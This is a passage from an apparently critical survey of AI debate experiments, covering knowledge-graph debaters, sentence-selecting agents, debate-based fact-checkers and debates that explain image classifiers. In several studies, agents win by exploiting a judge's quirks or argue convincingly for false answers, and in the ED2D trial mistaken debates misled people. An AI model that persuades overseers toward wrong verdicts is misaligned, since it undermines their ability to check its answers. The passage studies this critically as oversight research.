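That statement was about Margaret Thatcher and gave her religion as Methodism. It was true, because she had been both a Methodist and a member of the Church of England. One of the six facts gave her religion as Church of England. Others were that she had been a prime minister and a scientist, and that Friedrich Hayek had influenced her. None clearly pointed to Methodism. Participants had been warned in the instructions that people in the quiz could have several religions, but most still took the Church of England fact as refuting the statement.

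In this real example, a selection of true facts defeated a true answer. An agent that could make claims might have answered that Thatcher changed denomination, but R2D2's supporting agent could only walk through the graph in search of a fact about Methodism, and it didn't produce one.

The quiz gives some reassurance that R2D2 doesn't depend on a private code like the one with sea and sky. The participants had never trained with the agents, yet they could use much of the evidence. Sometimes a single fact settled the question. For example, one argument against the false statement that person 9 was female was that this person had won an award for best male country vocal performance.

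However, the quiz had no control group, such as people judging the same statements with no facts or with six randomly chosen facts about the same celebrity. Random facts might also have included a decisive award. The quiz also had only ten statements, and nine correct out of ten is statistically compatible with a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

Hildebrandt and colleagues saw the matching answers as a sign that the judge is "aligned with human intuition". The shared error is weak evidence for this, because if the judge and the majority had each missed one statement at random, they would have missed the same one a tenth of the time.

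### Arguments that make little sense

Hildebrandt and colleagues read the agents' arguments and found that they were usually reasonable, but quite often made no intuitive sense. They suspected that agents struggle to find good evidence when arguing for the false side. That would be good for oversight, because a false claim should be hard to defend. But a user who wants an explanation also has to read the arguments that make no sense.

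The opposing agent is at a disadvantage because a knowledge graph records only what is true. No triple can show that Mandela was not an actor. The agent can only offer a fact that makes it less likely that he was one, such as his work as a lawyer, but people can have two professions. The ban on revealing black pixels in the digit game was a similar handicap. R2D2 may therefore do better on relations that allow only one answer, such as place of birth, than on professions and religions. The published results don't break accuracy down this way.

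Many arguments also made their point in the first step and followed it with an irrelevant second step. In the quiz, one fact about Thatcher went from her ethnicity to a risk factor for testicular cancer. The researchers thought the judge might be ignoring the second steps, which would leave the agents without a useful reward for choosing them well. They didn't test this, but an easy test would be to replace the second steps with random ones and see whether the judge's scores change.

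The most serious problem for explanation is that users can't see some of the evidence. Agent 1's argument that Mandela was an actor depends on Campbell and DiCaprio being actors, which the graph records, and on people tending to have friends in the same profession. The path includes neither point. The judge can use both because its embeddings encode information about each entity's neighbours during training, but a user sees only a friendship and a romance. In this case the user can supply what's missing from general knowledge, but a biologist looking at an unfamiliar gene in Hetionet might not be able to.

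This also means that the judge has more information than the rules suggest. It cannot see the subject, but it has learned about nearly everything the subject's arrows lead to. The agents have the advantage that they can see which arrows start at this subject. The information gap between the agents and the judge is therefore rather narrow, and there is hardly any gap in ability.

In their workshop paper, Hildebrandt and colleagues describe how a user might correct R2D2. Suppose the system rejects the triple (Barack Obama, nationality, USA), and one of the arguments is that Obama was born in Kenya, an error picked up from an unreliable website. The user could notice the error, enter Hawaii as the place of birth and get the right classification. Hildebrandt and colleagues offered this as an illustration and did not test it.

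The Obama example also shows that, unlike in the digit game, an agent can base its argument on false evidence. An R2D2 agent cannot invent an arrow, so its arguments always match the database, even when the database is wrong. An opponent who could challenge a source would be useful.

### Later debates over graphs

Other research groups don't appear to have repeated the R2D2 experiments. Later systems have mostly replaced its small trained networks with language models, and several describe cooperation as "debate". In *Debate on Graph* (2024), a team of models in different roles discusses how to simplify a question that takes several steps to answer. In *Harnessing Diverse Perspectives* (2025), four agents discuss for up to three rounds whether a triple is wrong, then vote. About 12% of cases ended in a tie, which another agent resolved.

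Two papers in drug research each develop one of R2D2's ideas. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) finds paths in Hetionet and other biomedical graphs that could explain why a drug might treat a disease, but without an opposing agent. In *RareAgent* (2025), a proponent and a sceptic build a shared graph of evidence about a possible treatment. Each sees the current graph before choosing its next addition, so it can respond to what the other has added, which R2D2's agents could not do.

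Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing one-sided control in *DARE*. They tested a language model on *FactKG* (2023), a set of about 108,000 written claims that programs can check against a knowledge graph. The model selects relevant triples, argues for and against the claim, and gives each side a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the two scores differ by at least 0.5, the model reads the best argument from each side and decides. Otherwise it retrieves more triples, for up to five rounds.

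One claim was that Aaron Boogaard came from Canada, where French is one of the languages. The first search found only that Boogaard was born in Canada, and the scores were 0.55 for and 0.45 against. A second search found that French is a language of Canada. The scores changed to 0.95 for and 0.10 against, and the model correctly accepted the claim.

The full system was 88.12% accurate. When Li and colleagues had the model assess the evidence from only one perspective, accuracy fell to 63.20%. They attribute this 24.92-point drop to a strong bias towards accepting unopposed claims, and an opponent should correct that bias.

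A drop that large suggests that something else broke as well. The one-sided version had evidence from the graph, yet it did worse than BERT, an older language model that scored 65.20% after training on the claims alone. Part of the reason may be the rule for when to stop searching, which depends on the difference between two scores and cannot work the same way with only one. Li and colleagues could have separated the effect of this rule from the effect of removing one side by fixing the number of searches in both versions. The same model also plays both sides and the judge, so the experiment is about making one model more accurate and doesn't test debate with a weaker judge.

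## Selected sentences in question answering and fact verification

The digit game used one judge at a time, so its results can't show whether the winning pixels were good evidence or only happened to suit that network. Perez and colleagues tested this for text in 2019. Their agents selected sentences from a passage to convince one program, and the researchers then showed those sentences to other programs and to people.

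### One agent for each answer

The questions came from English exams for Chinese students. The RACE collection has written passages and four possible answers per question, and DREAM has dialogues and three possible answers. Teachers wrote the wrong answers to be plausible, so an agent defending one has some evidence to use. On SQuAD, a collection that does not supply wrong answers, agents learned to convince the judge only of the correct answer.

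The four kinds of judge first learned to answer questions from whole passages. Two of them, TFIDF and fastText, only compare the words in the passage with those in the question or the answers. The other two are a smaller and a larger version of the language model BERT. Guessing would score 25% on RACE. Given whole RACE passages, the word-matching judges answered 30% to 33% of questions correctly, the smaller BERT 65.4% and the larger BERT 69.4%.

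Each agent defends one answer. A search agent tries every sentence in the passage and keeps the one that makes the judge most confident in that answer. If it may show more, it searches again with the first choice in place. At each step, agent *i* picks the sentence *s* that maximises

*p*(answer *i* | *s* and the sentences already chosen, the question, the possible answers).

A learned agent is a BERT network that predicts how the judge would respond to each sentence, so it chooses a sentence without querying the judge. Neither kind of agent needs access to the correct answer.

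Agents can strongly sway a judge by searching for the right sentence. In one DREAM dialogue about machines of the future, they found a different line for each of the three answers, and each line made the larger BERT judge more than 99% confident in that answer.

### What one sentence does to a reader

Perez and colleagues took 100 questions from each collection and gathered five human responses for every possible answer. Readers saw the question, the possible answers and one sentence. The table shows how often they chose the answer the sentence was supposed to support.

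| Who picked the sentence | RACE: right answer | RACE: wrong answer | DREAM: right answer | DREAM: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no sentence shown) | 52.5% | 15.8% | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| People | 75.1% | 30.4% | 84.9% | 33.5% |
| Search agent, smaller BERT | 68.4% | 28.4% | 82.5% | 34.6% |
| Search agent, larger BERT | 71.0% | 29.9% | 79.4% | 38.7% |
| Learned agent, predicting the judge's confidence | 74.6% | 31.1% | 77.3% | 36.3% |

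On RACE, the learned agent was as persuasive as people who had picked sentences for the same purpose. Perez and colleagues note that it succeeded more than twice as often for right answers as for wrong ones, but most of that gap existed before readers saw any sentence, because they could often guess the right answer from the options alone. The agent's sentence raised a right answer's chance of being chosen by 22.1 points and a wrong answer's by 15.3, which nearly doubled the wrong answer's chance. Right answers had a much clearer advantage on DREAM, where they gained 34.0 points and wrong answers gained 7.9.

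The judge can guess some answers from the wording of the options. For instance, sweeping statements in exams are often false. One RACE question asks which statement about deserts is not true, and the judge correctly chose the option saying that there aren't any living things in them, whatever sentence an agent showed it.

### Evidence that works on a second judge

The researchers also tested each agent's sentences on the other machine judges, using the whole RACE test set. With no evidence, a judge picks an agent's assigned answer 25% of the time. When shown sentences from the best learned agents, judges those agents had never trained against picked it more than 46% of the time. Every agent's sentences still worked best on its own target judge, and the same sentences tended to work on similar models.

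Direct access to the judge helped search agents persuade that judge, but it didn't make their evidence more persuasive to people. Averaged over right and wrong answers on RACE, readers sided with the agent that searched against the smaller BERT 38.4% of the time, and with the learned agents that modelled the same BERT 40.0% to 42.0% of the time. Perez and colleagues suggest that exhaustive search sometimes finds a sentence that sways the judge because of a quirk in that model. Learned agents have trouble predicting such quirks, so they choose sentences that work for more ordinary reasons. The difference on RACE is small, and it didn't appear on DREAM, where the learned agents had far less training data.

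They give an example of such a quirk. A RACE question asks for a former name of Yueyang Tower, which the passage gives as South Tower. The agents for two wrong answers, Xianmei Tower and Sanzui Tower, each found a sentence that made the judge choose their answer, although neither sentence is evidence for it. According to Perez and colleagues, the judge answered correctly once it saw all four agents' sentences together. (Their caption gives that answer as B, but the marked correct answer is A.)

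This suggests a check that a supervisor can use without knowing the true answers. If evidence convinces one judge but not a second, the debater has probably exploited a weakness in the first. The judges must have different weaknesses, so two models from the same family would be a poor choice.

It also can't detect evidence for a wrong answer that convinces everyone, which is a wider danger. When people tried to pick the most convincing sentence for a wrong RACE answer, readers accepted the answer 30.4% of the time. When the learned agent picked the sentence, they accepted it 31.1% of the time. The agent's sentences were apparently misleading in an ordinary way, as true statements taken out of context. Adding more judges wouldn't help with that unless someone supplied the missing context.

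An opposing agent might do so. One passage says that carelessness causes many big fires, but it also mentions cigarettes, dry grass and fires that start on their own. When readers saw only one agent's sentence, they chose that agent's answer. When they saw all four sentences, they correctly chose carelessness.

### Answering from a fifth of the passage

To test this more widely, Perez and colleagues pooled one sentence from each agent and asked people to answer using only those sentences. They saw an average of 3.3 sentences instead of 18.2 on RACE, and 2.4 instead of 12.2 on DREAM.

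| What readers saw | RACE | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |
| Sentences from the best agents | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| Sentences people picked as useful for the question | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| Sentences most similar to the question (fastText) | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| First few sentences | 61.8% | 68.5% |
| Nothing | 52.5% | 43.3% |

Readers kept about nine tenths of their accuracy when given a fifth of the text. For debate, the most important comparison is with the question-only row, where sentences were chosen for their similarity to the question and not to support a side. The best agents beat this method by 3.5 and 4.7 points on the two collections, but each was the best of eight kinds of agent tested. Eight of the sixteen agent results were below the question-only method. With only 100 questions per collection, this is weak evidence that opposed agents choose better sentences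 than a neutral search.

It is also weak evidence about an exchange of arguments, because the agents each picked a single sentence at the same time and could not respond to one another's choices.

One comparison gives reason to doubt that stronger debaters help. On DREAM, people answered 83.8% of questions correctly with sentences from agents that searched against the smaller BERT, but 75.0% with sentences from agents that searched against the larger one. Perez and colleagues explain the drop by pointing to the single-sentence results, where the agents using the larger BERT were better at supporting wrong answers and worse at supporting right ones.

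### Longer passages and harder questions

Selected sentences also helped machine judges answer questions unlike those in their training. In one test, the smaller BERT trained only on short RACE passages, averaging 10 sentences, and then answered questions about RACE passages averaging 30 sentences and about long DREAM dialogues. In another, it trained on middle-school questions and then answered high-school ones.

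The agents competed in a round robin. In each round, two agents each supplied half the sentences over several turns. The judge's final confidence in an answer was its average confidence in that answer across the rounds that included the answer's agent.

| What the judge read | Long RACE passages | Long DREAM dialogues | High-school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 40.2% | 38.5% | 40.2% |
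| Random sentences | 44.7% | 48.2% | 47.0% |
| Whole passage | 44.1% | 65.0% | 50.7% |
| Agents searching against fastText | 50.2% | 64.2% | 50.8% |
| Agents searching against BERT | 49.6% | 68.9% | 53.0% |
| Learned agents | 50.0% | 66.9% | 51.9% |
| Whole passage, after training on all of RACE | 60.0% | 71.2% | 63.2% |

The BERT search agents improved on the whole passage by 5.5, 3.9 and 2.3 points. On high-school questions, the gains came mostly from the question types the judge had found hardest. The judge did worse on questions it could answer by matching words.

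The source of these gains is less clear. On long RACE passages, the agents that only matched words did best, so finding relevant sentences may have been enough. BERT could also read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the researchers cut the ends off longer passages. An agent that scores sentences one by one could have recovered information from the missing part. Finally, the round robin averaged several verdicts, while the control with random sentences used a single set. Averaging can help by itself, as in the 2026 image game. The DREAM result is the best sign that persuasion added something, because the BERT agents helped there and the fastText agents didn't.

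### Fact-checkers that collect both sides

Fact verification seems well suited to debate, since one side can argue for a claim and the other against it. The standard test before large language models was FEVER, a set of 185,455 claims to check against Wikipedia. A program must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient.

Most programs found documents, picked sentences, and then classified the claim. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) describes a simple approach to the last step, which is to join all the evidence into one string. Some programs kept evidence for different verdicts separate.

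*FAKTA* (Nadeem, Fang and colleagues, 2019) sorted the documents it found into those that agree with a claim, disagree with it or only discuss it. It averaged the classifier's scores over the documents to reach a verdict, and it highlighted sentences for each side. It was 41.21% accurate on FEVER with three possible verdicts and 59.35% with two, where random guessing would score 33% and 50%. The classifier labelled whatever documents the search engine returned, and no agent chose evidence in order to win.

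Wan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A DQN-based Approach to Finding Precise Evidences for Fact Verification*, came closer to having an advocate for each verdict. They were concerned that a large bundle of sentences may contain some that support the claim and others that refute it. One network therefore built three sets of up to five sentences, one each for "supports", "refutes" and "not enough info", and a final rule chose among them. Forty candidate sentences give 760,098 possible sets.

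This isn't a debate, because the network wasn't rewarded for persuading a judge. It earned a point for adding a correct piece of evidence to the set for the true verdict and lost a point for filling a set for a false verdict.

Using separate sets left far fewer unnecessary sentences in the evidence. A predicted set contained 1.07 on average, compared with 4.00 for the usual pipeline. For the claim that *Savages* was exclusively a German film, two earlier systems also returned sentences about a band called Savages, while the new one returned only the necessary sentence. The verdicts hardly improved, and the best version was 76.14% accurate on the test set, slightly below the best earlier system's 76.85%.

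*Detect Rumors on Twitter by Promoting Information Campaigns with Generative Adversarial Learning* (Ma, Gao and Wong, 2019) set up a real game. One network added supportive voices to discussions of rumours, and another added sceptical voices to discussions of claims that weren't rumours. Both were trained to fool a classifier, which trained on the original and altered discussions to become harder to mislead. The two networks worked on different claims and competed only with the classifier, not with each other.

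None of these three text systems was a game in which opposing agents argued before a judge. Hildebrandt and colleagues came closer with their knowledge graph agents.

Later systems that use language models still often separate the two sides without letting them argue. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) searches for evidence on a claim and on its negation, discards the sentences that both searches return, and gives the rest to a single model. *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model* (2024) divides existing reports about a news item into two competing parties and compares their quality. It assumes that reports on the true side tend to be more informative and better argued. This assumption is close to the hope behind the 2018 debate proposal, and it would fail for a well-written false report.

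### A moderator that wouldn't decide

*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DebateCV, a proper debate about evidence. One language model argues that a claim is true and another argues that it is false, and both have the same documents. A third model, the moderator, summarises each round, ends the debate when nothing new appears, and chooses one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence.

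He and colleagues tested it on 500 real claims from AVeriTeC, which draws on 50 fact-checking organisations. GPT-4o-Mini played both debaters. The table gives accuracy with automatically retrieved evidence. "Alone" means one model read the evidence and reasoned step by step. The last two columns show results after training the model on 3,068 other claims with known verdicts.

| Model giving the verdict | Alone | Debate | Alone, after training | Debate, after training |
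|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.8% | 65.4% | – | – |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 62.8% | 54.8% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 53.8% | 70.2% | 72.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 62.6% | 54.2% | 68.2% | 72.6% |

Without training, debate made three of the four models about eight points worse. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with evidence collected by people and with evidence from a second search system. Across all three sources of evidence, untrained debate did worse than the same model working alone in 11 of 12 cases.

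The main fault was a bias towards neutral verdicts. The untrained Llama moderator gave the verdict "not enough evidence" to 25.0% of the claims that deserved a different one. Its false positive rate for "conflicting evidence" was 6.3%.

This moderator was less accurate in longer debates. It was right on 69% of the claims it settled in one round, 38% of those that took two and 31% of those that took three. Harder claims probably took more rounds, so the extra rounds may not have caused the errors.

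He and colleagues suspect that the moderator avoids contradicting either debater. Another likely cause is that the rules guarantee a case for each side, so even a debater defending a false claim always finds something to say, which can make lopsided evidence look balanced. Many debate experiments would not reveal this failure because the judge must pick one of two answers.

To train the moderator, He and colleagues ran debates on the 3,068 claims. For each of the 936 claims that the untrained moderator got wrong, GPT-4o wrote a justification that led from the debate to the true verdict. The moderator was then trained on its correct verdicts and these corrected ones. The false positive rates fell to 0.4% and 1.1%.

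Training added 19 points to the Llama moderator's accuracy. Debate beat a single trained model by much less, 2.6 points for Llama and 4.4 for Qwen. The single model had no help from GPT-4o-Mini, but the strength of the debaters can't explain much of debate's lead, because accuracy was almost the same, at 72.6%, when Llama also played both debaters.

The debates sometimes worked as intended. One claim was that New Zealand's Abortion Act doesn't require medical care for babies born alive after an abortion. Two single-model systems accepted it because parliament had rejected amendments that would have added such a duty. The opposing debater replied that the amendments were redundant because the Act already contained the duty, and the moderator correctly refuted the claim.

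Because the moderator's training needed true verdicts, the untrained results are the more relevant ones for oversight, and they are mostly bad.

### When the debate reaches the wrong verdict

He and colleagues also had 36 people with training in journalism or communications rate the moderator's justifications, which scored higher than a single trained model's for evidence, reasoning and honesty about uncertainty. But the sample was 50 claims that both systems had judged correctly. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, measured how readers are affected when a debate reaches the wrong verdict.

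ED2D has two teams of four agents, one arguing that a claim is true and the other that it is fake. The teams go through opening statements, rebuttals, free debate and closing statements, and can use passages from Wikipedia during the free debate. A panel of judges then divides seven points between the teams on each of five criteria, including factuality and quality of reasoning. Because seven is odd, no criterion can end in a tie, and ED2D always reaches a verdict. All the debaters and judges are instances of GPT-4o.

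Han and colleagues tested ED2D on 448 claims that the fact-checking website Snopes had examined between January and June 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. ED2D was 77.9% accurate, compared with 69.4% for a single GPT-4o with retrieved evidence and 70.7% for a plain debate between two agents with evidence. Adding an opponent therefore raised accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, and most of the improvement came with ED2D's more elaborate procedure.

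The human trial had 200 native English speakers. Half saw claims that ED2D had judged correctly, and half saw claims it had got wrong. Each half was split into four groups of 25. One group saw only the claims, and the others also saw ED2D's verdict with the debate and its evidence, the Snopes article, or both. Everyone judged 10 true and 10 false claims, with a bonus for accuracy and a warning that some explanations might be unreliable AI output. The table shows how often participants were right.

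| Participants saw | ED2D right: false claims | ED2D right: true claims | ED2D wrong: false claims | ED2D wrong: true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 63.6% | 67.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| ED2D | 80.4% | 81.2% | 42.0% | 52.0% |
| Snopes | 85.6% | 88.8% | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 88.0% | 92.4% | 68.0% | 75.6% |

When ED2D was right, it raised participants' accuracy by 16.8 points on false claims and 13.8 on true ones. Han and colleagues call this comparable to human experts, although the Snopes articles did five to eight points better. When ED2D was wrong, accuracy fell by 17.6 points on false claims and 16.8 on true ones. Average belief in the false claims it had endorsed rose from 3.80 to 4.44 on a seven-point scale, and willingness to share them from 3.09 to 3.55. Participants who read the expert article alongside ED2D's mistaken case were still 13.2 points less accurate on false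 claims than those who read only the article.

The debates thus moved people towards ED2D's verdict about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, so they didn't help people notice the system's errors, as a debate is supposed to do. If the claims in the trial were typical of all 448, reading ED2D's debates would raise people's accuracy from about 65% to about 73%, but accepting every verdict without reading the debate would raise it to 77.9%.

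Participants who had seen only correct verdicts kept some benefit afterward. On ten new claims without explanations, those who had read ED2D's debates were 75.9% accurate, compared with 66.9% for those who had seen only claims.

Participants read a finished debate with the winner already announced, so their task was more like listening to one confident adviser than judging a debate. Han and colleagues can't tell how much of the harm came from the arguments and how much from the verdict. Showing some people the transcript without the verdict, and others the verdict without the transcript, would separate the two effects.

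## Debates that explain an image classifier

Some researchers use debate to explain a decision that an image classifier has already made. They ask why the classifier labelled a picture "cat", whether or not it shows a cat. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the decision. If a classifier labels a house cat "wild animal" because of the grass behind it, a faithful explanation points to the grass. Irving and colleagues used a different standard for their pixel debates, which they scored against the image's true class.

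### Arguing with the classifier's own features

In *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates*, Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022) drew the debaters' arguments from the classifier's internal features, the lists of numbers it computes from a picture and uses to determine the class. These numbers vary continuously, so a debater has nothing definite to point to. The researchers therefore replaced each list with a code from a "codebook", a finite set learned from the data. They trained a second network, the surrogate, to predict the original classifier's output from the codes, including its mistakes.

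In *Object-Centric Explananda via Agent Negotiation*, a thesis that Kori and Toni supervised at Imperial College London, Teoh (2025) sets out the rules of the debate. Player 1 supports the classifier's decision and player 2 opposes it. They take turns picking codes. After each pair of picks, the program gives the surrogate only those two codes and measures how much its confidence in the predicted class differs from its confidence with the full set. If the difference is within a set threshold, player 1 gains a point and player 2 loses one. If it is larger, player 2 gains a point and player 1 loses one.

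Suppose the threshold is 10 percentage points and the surrogate is 90% confident in "cat" when it has every code. If the two chosen codes alone give 85%, player 1 scores. If they give 60%, player 2 scores. The rule ignores the direction of the shift, so if the full set gives 60% and the pair gives 90%, player 2 scores even though the surrogate is more confident in "cat" with the pair alone.

At the end, each player names a class based on all the codes both have shown, and the surrogate classifies the same codes. If only one player's class matches the surrogate's, that player gains a point and the other loses one. The surrogate is in effect the judge, and the game is zero-sum.

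Each player is a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of the codes played so far, so unlike R2D2's agents, it can respond to its opponent. The zero-sum reward doesn't guarantee a readable debate, so training also encourages each player to concentrate on a few codes and to make arguments that are similar to one another but different from its opponent's.

Kori and colleagues tested the system on geometric shapes, MNIST digits and AFHQ, a collection of high-resolution animal faces. In one AFHQ debate, player 1 highlighted parts of a cat's picture to support "cat", and player 2 highlighted other parts to support "wild". The researchers evaluated the debates for faithfulness and completeness, and added two measures of their own, consensus and split ratio. None of these metrics assesses how well people understand the result.

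All three researchers later co-wrote *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (Teoh, Glocker and colleagues, 2025), where they call the method's explanations interpretable but find that relying on a surrogate limited their faithfulness. Teoh also reports in a thesis that the codes often correspond to ambiguous regions of the image.

A surrogate can mislead because it can give the same answers as the original classifier for different reasons. For example, a classifier might recognise cats by their collars while its surrogate recognises them by their ears. If every cat in the test set wears a collar, the two could agree on every picture, and a debate about ears would seem to explain a decision based on collars. A stricter test would be to cover the highlighted regions in the original picture and check whether the original classifier's output changes.

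### Two readings of the same evidence

*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) drops the shared judge. In its method, FAX, the proponent argues for the classifier's top-ranked class and the opponent argues for the second-ranked. Each class has its own codebook and agent, and the agent uses its own small classifier to evaluate all the evidence shown so far.

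The exchange is "free" because the agents may disagree about which side a piece of evidence favours. Kori and colleagues illustrate this with two people deciding whether to eat at a pizzeria. One says it is highly recommended, and the other objects that the pizza has pineapple on it. The first person likes pineapple and so treats the objection as another reason to go.

FAX applies the same idea to codes. The agents take turns showing one code each. When an agent receives a code from the other side, it runs its own classifier with and without that code. It records the code as an attack if its confidence in the predicted class falls, and as support otherwise. The exchange ends when the agents agree or when new codes add little to the earlier ones.

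The rewards in FAX also come from the agents' own classifiers, not from a judge. The proponent's reward is higher when its confidence in the predicted class is high, and the opponent's is higher when its confidence in that class is low. Neither agent is rewarded for changing the other's evaluation, so neither has a direct incentive to look for evidence that would do so.

### Comparing FAX with heatmaps

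Kori and colleagues used four measures:

- Correctness is how often the surrogate, given an image's codes, names the true class.
- Completeness is how often the surrogate, given the codes from the debate, names the class that the original classifier chose.
- Consensus is how often the two agents' classifiers end in agreement.
- The persuasion rate is how often the opponent ends up with the proponent's initial view.

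The researchers tested FAX on AFHQ and on FFHQ, a collection of human faces. They used classifiers trained on correct labels, classifiers trained with 10% of the labels randomly switched, and untrained classifiers. They compared FAX with Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT, SHAP and LIME, four standard methods that estimate how much each part of a picture contributed to a decision, often shown as a heatmap. The table gives the results for DenseNet-121, one of the two classifier designs they tested. "Best other" is the highest completeness among the four standard methods.

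| Images and training | Classifier's accuracy | FAX correctness | FAX completeness | Best other | Consensus | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFHQ, correct labels | 96% | 78% | 99% | 70% | 24% | 27% |
| AFHQ, mislabelled | 47% | 71% | 91% | 47% | 44% | 41% |
| AFHQ, untrained | 32% | 55% | 72% | 36% | 26% | 77% |
| FFHQ, correct labels | 92% | 96% | 96% | 74% | 42% | 33% |
| FFHQ, mislabelled | 61% | 91% | 100% | 48% | 54% | 50% |
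| FFHQ, untrained | 48% | 53% | 97% | 41% | 9% | 38% |

FAX had the highest completeness in every condition and the highest correctness in all but one, the untrained FFHQ classifier. Kori and colleagues conclude that FAX is more faithful than the standard methods.

Correctness can't support that conclusion, because it compares the surrogate with the truth instead of with the classifier. The mislabelled FFHQ classifier was right 61% of the time, so a perfect copy of it would be too. Its surrogate was right 91% of the time. If both figures refer to the same images and labels, the two networks must have disagreed on at least 30% of the images, so the surrogate's high correctness is evidence against its faithfulness.

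Completeness is a better measure, but FAX has an advantage on it because its surrogate was trained across the whole dataset to reproduce the classifier's output. None of the standard methods includes such a network. The codes in a debate may also reveal part of the answer, because they come from the codebooks of the classifier's top two classes. A surrogate that recognised the codebooks could rule out every other class without learning anything about the picture. An easy control would be to replace the agents' choices with random codes from the same two codebooks. If completeness stayed as high, the agents' choices would have contributed nothing to it.

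The untrained classifiers show that debates can reflect a classifier's decisions faithfully even when many of those decisions are wrong. On FFHQ, the untrained classifier was right on only 48% of images, yet the surrogate reproduced its decisions from the debates 97% of the time. An explanation method should do this, since people have most reason to inspect a classifier that is wrong. But high completeness doesn't show that the classifier's decisions are good.

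### When agreement is a warning

Kori and colleagues train the agents in FAX to disagree, so they interpret frequent agreement as a sign that information has leaked between the codebooks. For example, if some cats in the training data are labeled "wild", features of cats can end up in the codebook for "wild". The two agents then share much of their evidence and agree more easily. In most debate systems, by contrast, an opponent's concession is a good sign for the answer.

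The results fit this explanation. Consensus and the persuasion rate were both higher for classifiers trained on mislabelled data than for correctly trained ones, on both datasets and with both classifier designs. The largest change was with ResNet-18 on FFHQ, where consensus rose from 31% to 90%. Someone who treated agreement as a sign of reliability would have trusted the classifiers trained on mislabelled data most. Kori and colleagues don't measure the leak directly, though they could have checked how similar the codebooks were. The wrong labels may also have done more damage than expected, because accuracy on AFHQ fell from 96% to 47% after the researchers switched only 10% of the labels.

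The results for untrained classifiers are harder to interpret. Kori and colleagues write that agents reach less consensus and persuade each other less often when the classifier is untrained. But across the two datasets and two designs, the untrained classifier had the lowest consensus in only two of four cases, and it had the highest persuasion rate in the other two.

The term "persuasion" is also misleading for some of these debates. For the untrained AFHQ classifier in the table, the opponent ended with the proponent's initial view 77% of the time, but the two agents ended in agreement only 26% of the time. So in at least 51% of the debates, the proponent must have abandoned its initial view while the opponent ended up holding it. A user would learn little about the classifier from debates in which the agents swap sides.

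### Counting arguments about birds

A debate that is part of the classifier needs no surrogate. *Interpretable Image Classification Through an Argumentative Dialog Between Encoders* (Thauvin, Herbin and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, DEBATES. Two agents exchange arguments under formal rules, and a simple count of those arguments decides the class.

The prototype agent compares the picture with labelled training photos, called prototypes, and treats the five closest as similar. The attribute agent uses another network to detect named features, such as a black head. Each agent has information the other lacks. For example, the attribute agent has no access to a prototype's species until the prototype agent cites that prototype.

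The prototype agent first proposes the most common label among the similar photos. The attribute agent asks why, and the prototype agent must cite a similar photo with that label or drop the proposal. The attribute agent can object that the photo and the picture differ in some attribute. The prototype agent can reject the objection if the similar photos all contradict the detected attribute. An agent with no arguments left concedes, and the prototype agent moves on to the next label. The program then subtracts the arguments against each label from the arguments for it. The label with the highest total wins, with ties going to the label proposed first.

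Thauvin and colleagues illustrate the rules with a made-up case. Of the three photos most similar to the picture, one shows a Sooty albatross and two show Laysan albatrosses. The attribute agent detects an orange beak and no black head.

| Label | Arguments for | Arguments against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laysan | a similar Laysan photo; no similar photo has an orange beak, so the detection is doubtful; a second similar Laysan photo | the first Laysan photo has no orange beak, but the picture does | 3 − 1 = 2 |
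| Sooty | a similar Sooty photo | the Sooty photo has a black head, but the picture doesn't | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The system therefore answers "Laysan". The exchange also suggests two faults to investigate. The prototype agent found the picture similar to photos of both species, so it may have trouble telling the species apart. The attribute agent may have mistaken a yellow beak for an orange one.

Counting arguments makes the decision easy to follow, but it gives them all the same weight, so a feature that rules out a species counts no more than a minor difference in colour. The explanation also doesn't cover how the two networks reach their outputs, such as why two photos count as similar or why the detector found an orange beak.

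The researchers tested DEBATES on 200 classes of birds and 102 classes of flowers. They compared it with a simple vote among the five most similar photos, using either of two pretrained networks, DINO and DINOv2, to measure similarity.

| Method | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Vote, DINO | 68.72% | 80.92% |
| DEBATES, DINO | 70.29% | 83.67% |
| Vote, DINOv2 | 86.65% | 99.67% |
| DEBATES, DINOv2 | 86.69% | 99.67% |

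The attribute agent helped the weaker network a little and made almost no difference to the stronger one. On birds, the gain was 0.04 points, or about two photos in a test set of nearly 6,000. Thauvin and colleagues also note that DEBATES with DINOv2 beat two established transparent classifiers, which scored 80.1% and 80.2% on birds. But the simple vote beat them by almost the same margin, so the advantage comes from DINOv2. The useful result is that the dialogue did not lower accuracy, since methods that make a classifier transparent often do.

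The best evidence for DEBATES comes from debugging. The researchers examined conflicts between the agents and found that DINO treated all photos of a bird held in a hand as similar, whatever the species, and did the same with photos of flowers with a bee on them. They removed 73 prototypes, until birds held in a hand no longer appeared in the dialogues, which eliminated 13 errors on the test set. They also found mistakes in the data, such as photos of the yellow-bellied flycatcher with no yellow belly recorded.

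An improvement of thirteen errors is small, and it may not carry over fully to new photos because the researchers measured it on the same test set. Still, people used the arguments to find a fault and then fixed it, which is a practical benefit that completeness scores can't show. Kori and colleagues leave to future work whether FAX can uncover such shortcuts.

### Agents that try to agree

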